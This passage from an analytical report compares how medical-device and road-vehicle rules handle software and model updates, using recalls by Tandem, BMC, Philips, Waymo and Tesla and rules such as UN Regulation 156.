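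The notified body's assessment can include access to the data and the model. Locherer and colleagues mention a possible shortage of bodies qualified to do this work. They also note that the EU's new machinery rules require outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", but that neither those rules nor the AI Act defines the term. It is therefore unclear whether a detector that stays frozen for a month and is then replaced would qualify.

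The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. A European Commission proposal from December 2025, if adopted, would apply the Act's requirements to medical devices through medical-device law instead of directly.

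### Recalls after software releases

An update can cause harm without changing the part of a device that treats the patient. In February 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that works with its insulin pumps. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down sooner than expected and stop delivering insulin. The FDA's notice of the 2024 recall covered about 86,000 devices and listed 224 injuries and no deaths. Testing the app alone would probably not have revealed the danger. Testers needed to run the phone and pump together long enough to see the battery drain.

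BMC's 2026 recall looks similar, but the faulty software did not arrive as an update to machines already in patients' homes. The company's notice, *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)* (FDA, 2026), covers 20,160 breathing machines with built-in software that could shut them down during use under heavy demand. According to Respiratory Therapy, BMC made the affected machines in September and October 2024 and upgraded them at the importer's warehouse by the end of that year, so the update was the remedy.

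BMC did not report the repair to the FDA until July 2026, after the warning letter. It then found that up to 196 machines might have missed the upgrade. The company had received no complaints or reports of serious harm from the fault. But the record of a completed fix was unreliable, as it was with Ford's unconfirmed repairs.

Reprogramming a device during repair can also introduce errors. The FDA reports that a supplier's programming error during rework could leave some Philips breathing machines in the wrong treatment mode, with three reported injuries and no deaths. None of these recalls involved a retrained model, but they fit the pattern in the FDA's older recall count, in which makers had introduced most software defects through later changes. A change control plan that tested only a model's accuracy would miss faults like a draining battery.

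### Who judges the maker's tests

Critics of change control plans object that the maker writes the criteria, collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether its own update has passed. Defenders reply that the FDA authorises the criteria before the maker knows the results, so the maker can't lower the pass mark to pass a poor update. Makers also run most of the tests themselves for an ordinary 510(k). The main difference is that an FDA reviewer reads those results before the product goes on sale, whereas under a plan the maker keeps the update's results in its own files.

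Advance authorisation defends well against moving the pass mark, but less well where the maker has to use judgement, for example in deciding whether a patient was really unstable or whether a failed test deserves another attempt. The FDA can inspect the maker's records and, according to Baumhardt, may refuse to clear a plan if the company has a poor record of following quality rules. But inspections can come late. BMC approved the report on its design changes in March 2025, inspectors visited its US importer in December, and the warning letter followed in May 2026. BMC's clearance predates these plans, but a company that updated monthly could have released 14 versions between the report's approval and the warning letter.

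Hospitals and researchers see even less. The FDA recommends that makers publish a summary of the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, and tell users how each update performs. Makers can withhold trade secrets, and the agency doesn't intend to review properly made updates again when the maker next files a submission. Outsiders may therefore learn that an update passed its tests but be unable to check the test cases.

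An independent laboratory could do much of this checking without delaying updates for months. It would hold the test cases, have its own experts label them, run each release on them, and send the results to both the maker and the FDA. The guidance doesn't require this, but a maker could write it into its plan.

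## What road-vehicle rules require of a software update

Road-vehicle rules also leave most of the testing to the maker. Countries follow one of two systems. Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker sells it, and some later software updates need approval too. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts if a vehicle turns out to be unsafe. An airport tug that never uses public roads usually falls outside both systems.

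### Type approval and UN Regulation 156

The main type-approval rule for updates is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. It has applied to all newly produced vehicles in the European Union since July 2024, according to Entner-Gómez's *After the Update Lands*. It covers updates installed in a workshop as well as over the air, according to the software company itemis.

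To get a vehicle type approved, a maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures and records it uses to prepare and deliver updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, according to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021). The approval authority therefore examines how the maker handles updates in general rather than each update.

Suppose a carmaker finds that its lane-keeping assistance sometimes follows old road markings at roadworks. It retrains the camera model and plans to send the update to 400,000 cars. It must first identify which cars have compatible hardware and software, and which of their other systems depend on the model.

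The maker then assesses whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. The maker gives the approved software for each regulated system an identification number, the RXSWIN, which an inspector can read from the car. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of a number for the software in the steering system, which has its own UN regulation. If the new camera model changes the approved steering function, the maker has to ask the authority to extend the approval and may have to repeat some tests. Otherwise, the maker records why no extension is needed and releases the update without asking the authority.

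Installing an update on a road vehicle requires security checks and a return to a safe state, as it does on the tug. The maker must also tell the owner what the update will change. If the update needs a skilled step, such as recalibrating a sensor, a qualified person must be present. A fleet that updates without technicians, as the tugs do, could not install such an update overnight.

For learned models, the rules' weakest point is that the maker itself decides whether an update affects an approval. A retrained model may pass all the approval tests and still do worse in situations those tests don't cover. The RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two different camera models can have the same RXSWIN, although the maker must know which versions it covers.

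The UN is still working out how the rule applies to cars already on the road. In a 2021 slide presentation, Zastrow, of the car maker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise their laws so that makers could change approved functions after registration. A clarification of the amended regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, requires an RXSWIN for every system approval assessed during such an update. In May 2026, a UN group was still reviewing proposals on how long approvals remain valid, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

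ISO 24089, an international standard from 2023, gives makers a more detailed way to organise this work. It covers the company's procedures, the servers that send updates, the vehicle's own functions, and the planning of each update campaign. Following the standard is voluntary and doesn't replace the certificate. The standard doesn't specify how well a retrained model has to perform.

### UN rules for automated driving

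UN Regulation 157 already covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so even if adopted in June, the new regulation could not apply before about the start of 2027.

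Besides driving tests, the draft would require the maker to have an audited safety management system and a safety case for the automated driving system. After approval, the maker would have to monitor the vehicles, report serious events and keep the safety case valid when it changes the software. A change that affected the approval would still need an extension. These duties would suit monthly retraining better than a single test at the start would, but much would still depend on the maker's own assessment of each change. A parallel text is intended for countries that don't use type approval, including the United States. Those countries would have to turn it into national law.

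### Self-certification in the United States

A US maker could send out the same lane-keeping update without seeking approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards but doesn't approve vehicles before sale, and no federal standard covers lane-keeping assistance. The maker must not knowingly disable safety equipment that the standards require, but otherwise it decides how much testing is enough.

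If the maker concludes that its cars have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. This counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software download. If following old road markings was a safety defect, the maker must file a recall report for the update that corrects it.

NHTSA can learn of a defect in the new release from crash reports, complaints, the press or the manufacturer. It can then open a preliminary evaluation, followed by a deeper engineering analysis. If problems continue after a recall, it can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy worked. It can also demand records. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to Waymo, the agency warned of fines for failing to respond of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

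### Waymo and the school buses

That request concerned Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, whose cars had been passing stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to wait while a school bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended.

Waymo described the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on while the stop arm was still out. The older feature had not caused this before the August release, so the fault is a clear example of a change in one part of a system causing an error in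 another.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction on all affected cars in stages from 5 to 17 November. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation after a media report about a car driving around a bus in Atlanta. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

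The Austin school district filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some of the November violations may have involved cars that did not yet have the correction, but that can't explain a violation on 1 December. The district said this incident showed that the changes "did not resolve the issue", as Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reported. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

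One of the later cases appears to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes the incident. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

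In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

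Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the correction, but that doesn't show that it had no effect, because the period after it was much longer than the two months before. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public can't check the real rates because NHTSA's filing hides the total. The query is open, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy was inadequate.

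### What would have revealed the gap

Waymo stated in its recall report that the correction passed validation but didn't describe the tests. Sorting the earlier violations by cause would probably have shown that correcting one fault was not enough. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that, in the Atlanta case, Waymo said its car had approached from an angle where it could not see the bus's lights and stop sign. Changing the car's priorities would not help if it hadn't detected the active signals. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the August release.

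Waymo could have tested the corrected software on its recordings of every known violation. If the car would still have driven on in any of them, the correction was incomplete. For cases that depended on how the car moved, engineers could have rebuilt the scene in a simulator or on a track with a real bus.

The January case would have needed a different test, because the software stopped the car and sent the assistants a reasonable question. Waymo could have shown its assistants recorded scenes of buses with and without active signals and counted the wrong answers. If cars sent 500 questions a week about buses and assistants got 1% wrong, that would be five wrong answers a week, however good the driving software was.

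Waymo was unlikely to discover the gap from driving experience alone during the 12 days it took to install the correction on every car. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week. If the correction had removed only half the problem, the whole fleet would still have had a 43% chance of going a week without a citation. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one citation, Waymo would have needed about three and a half weeks with the correction on the whole fleet, or 35 weeks with it on a tenth of the fleet.

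On 3 December, two weeks after the correction had reached every car, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the evidence needed to judge it, including how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, what tests Waymo had done and what pass criteria it had used.

### Two Tesla recalls

On 23 October 2021, Tesla began sending version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta to drivers who were testing it. Despite its name, this was a driver-assistance system that the driver had to supervise. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected braking. According to Tesla's recall report, two computer chips could lose contact with each other when a car woke from standby, which made the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles.

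Tesla stopped the release the next day, returned some cars to the earlier version and began sending out a corrected one on 25 October. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles. By 29 October all but 17 had the correction, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. A test that put cars into standby and woke them might have caught the fault, because it was common enough for drivers to notice at once and engineers could easily check whether the chips were communicating again.

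The December 2023 recall of Autopilot, another driver-assistance system, was much harder to judge. It covered about 2.03 million vehicles, nearly every Tesla on US roads. NHTSA had investigated crashes in which drivers using Autopilot were not paying enough attention. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out an update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention.

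In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy. It knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update, and its own first tests had raised concerns. It noted that owners had to switch on part of the remedy and could easily switch it off. The agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion. A test can confirm that a warning appears, but to show that drivers would pay more attention, Tesla would need to study them, ideally by comparing drivers with and without the update.

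### What each model catches

| Problem with an update | Under UN Regulation 156 | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't fit some vehicles | The maker's certified procedures must check this before installation | The maker decides how to check |
| It changes an approved or regulated function | The maker must identify this and ask for an extension | The maker certifies that the vehicle still meets the standards |
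| It causes an error that no official test covers | Only the maker's own tests can catch it before release | Only the maker's own tests can catch it before release |
| It repairs a defect only partly | The authority reviews it beforehand only if it affects an approval | NHTSA may open a recall query afterwards |

The UN model is stronger against mistakes in record-keeping and against changes to functions that already have an official test. Entner-Gómez argues from Ford's unconfirmed repairs that even good procedures don't guarantee that a vehicle is running the software listed in its records. The US model produces detailed public documents about what went wrong, but only after the software is on the road. Type-approval countries check software before release and can also order recalls afterwards.

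The UN model probably would not have stopped Waymo's August release. An authority might have asked for an extension because the release changed how the car predicted other traffic. But it would have found the fault only if its tests, or Waymo's, included a car waiting behind a stopped school bus long enough to treat the bus as an obstruction. No good comparison shows which model leads to fewer injuries from updates, since countries also differ in their roads, traffic and reporting.

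### Do fast updates make up for missed faults?

Makers argue that over-the-air updates repair faults faster than any approval system would allow, and the Tesla release of 2021 supports them. Most owners had working software within a week, whereas recalls that need a workshop visit can leave cars unrepaired for years. If an authority had taken a month to approve the correction, drivers would have had to go without the new version or put up with sudden braking.

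Downloading the fix is often the quickest part of a repair. Waymo corrected its last car eight weeks after the first known school-bus case, and more than five of those weeks had passed before it decided to install the correction. The fault had also spread across the fleet by download.

A fast repair can also fail. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars prioritised avoiding other hazards, or they didn't recognise the zone. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). From 1 October to 9 November its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents, as AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its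 ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reported from a later filing. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and stopped freeway trips until it had a better solution.

Restricting where or when a vehicle drives can protect people sooner than a new release, and it works even if engineers have misunderstood the cause. After Waymo cars drove into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 while still developing a remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA. Austin's schools similarly asked Waymo to pause its cars while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A pause would have prevented both the software's errors and the remote assistant's.

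Waymo argued that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. If passengers switched to human-driven taxis during the pause, some of those drivers would also pass buses illegally. But a fair comparison needs the number of violations per bus encounter, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. Still, stopping service for a few hours on school days would have been a small sacrifice while Waymo found out whether its correction worked.

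Waymo also wants further talks about how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The current procedure fits such software awkwardly. In May 2025, for example, the company recalled software that it had begun replacing the previous November, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows. A simpler report might suit repairs that a maker can install in days. But it would still need to describe the fault and list the affected versions and repair dates. Without these details, nobody outside the company could have noticed that violations continued after the school-bus correction.
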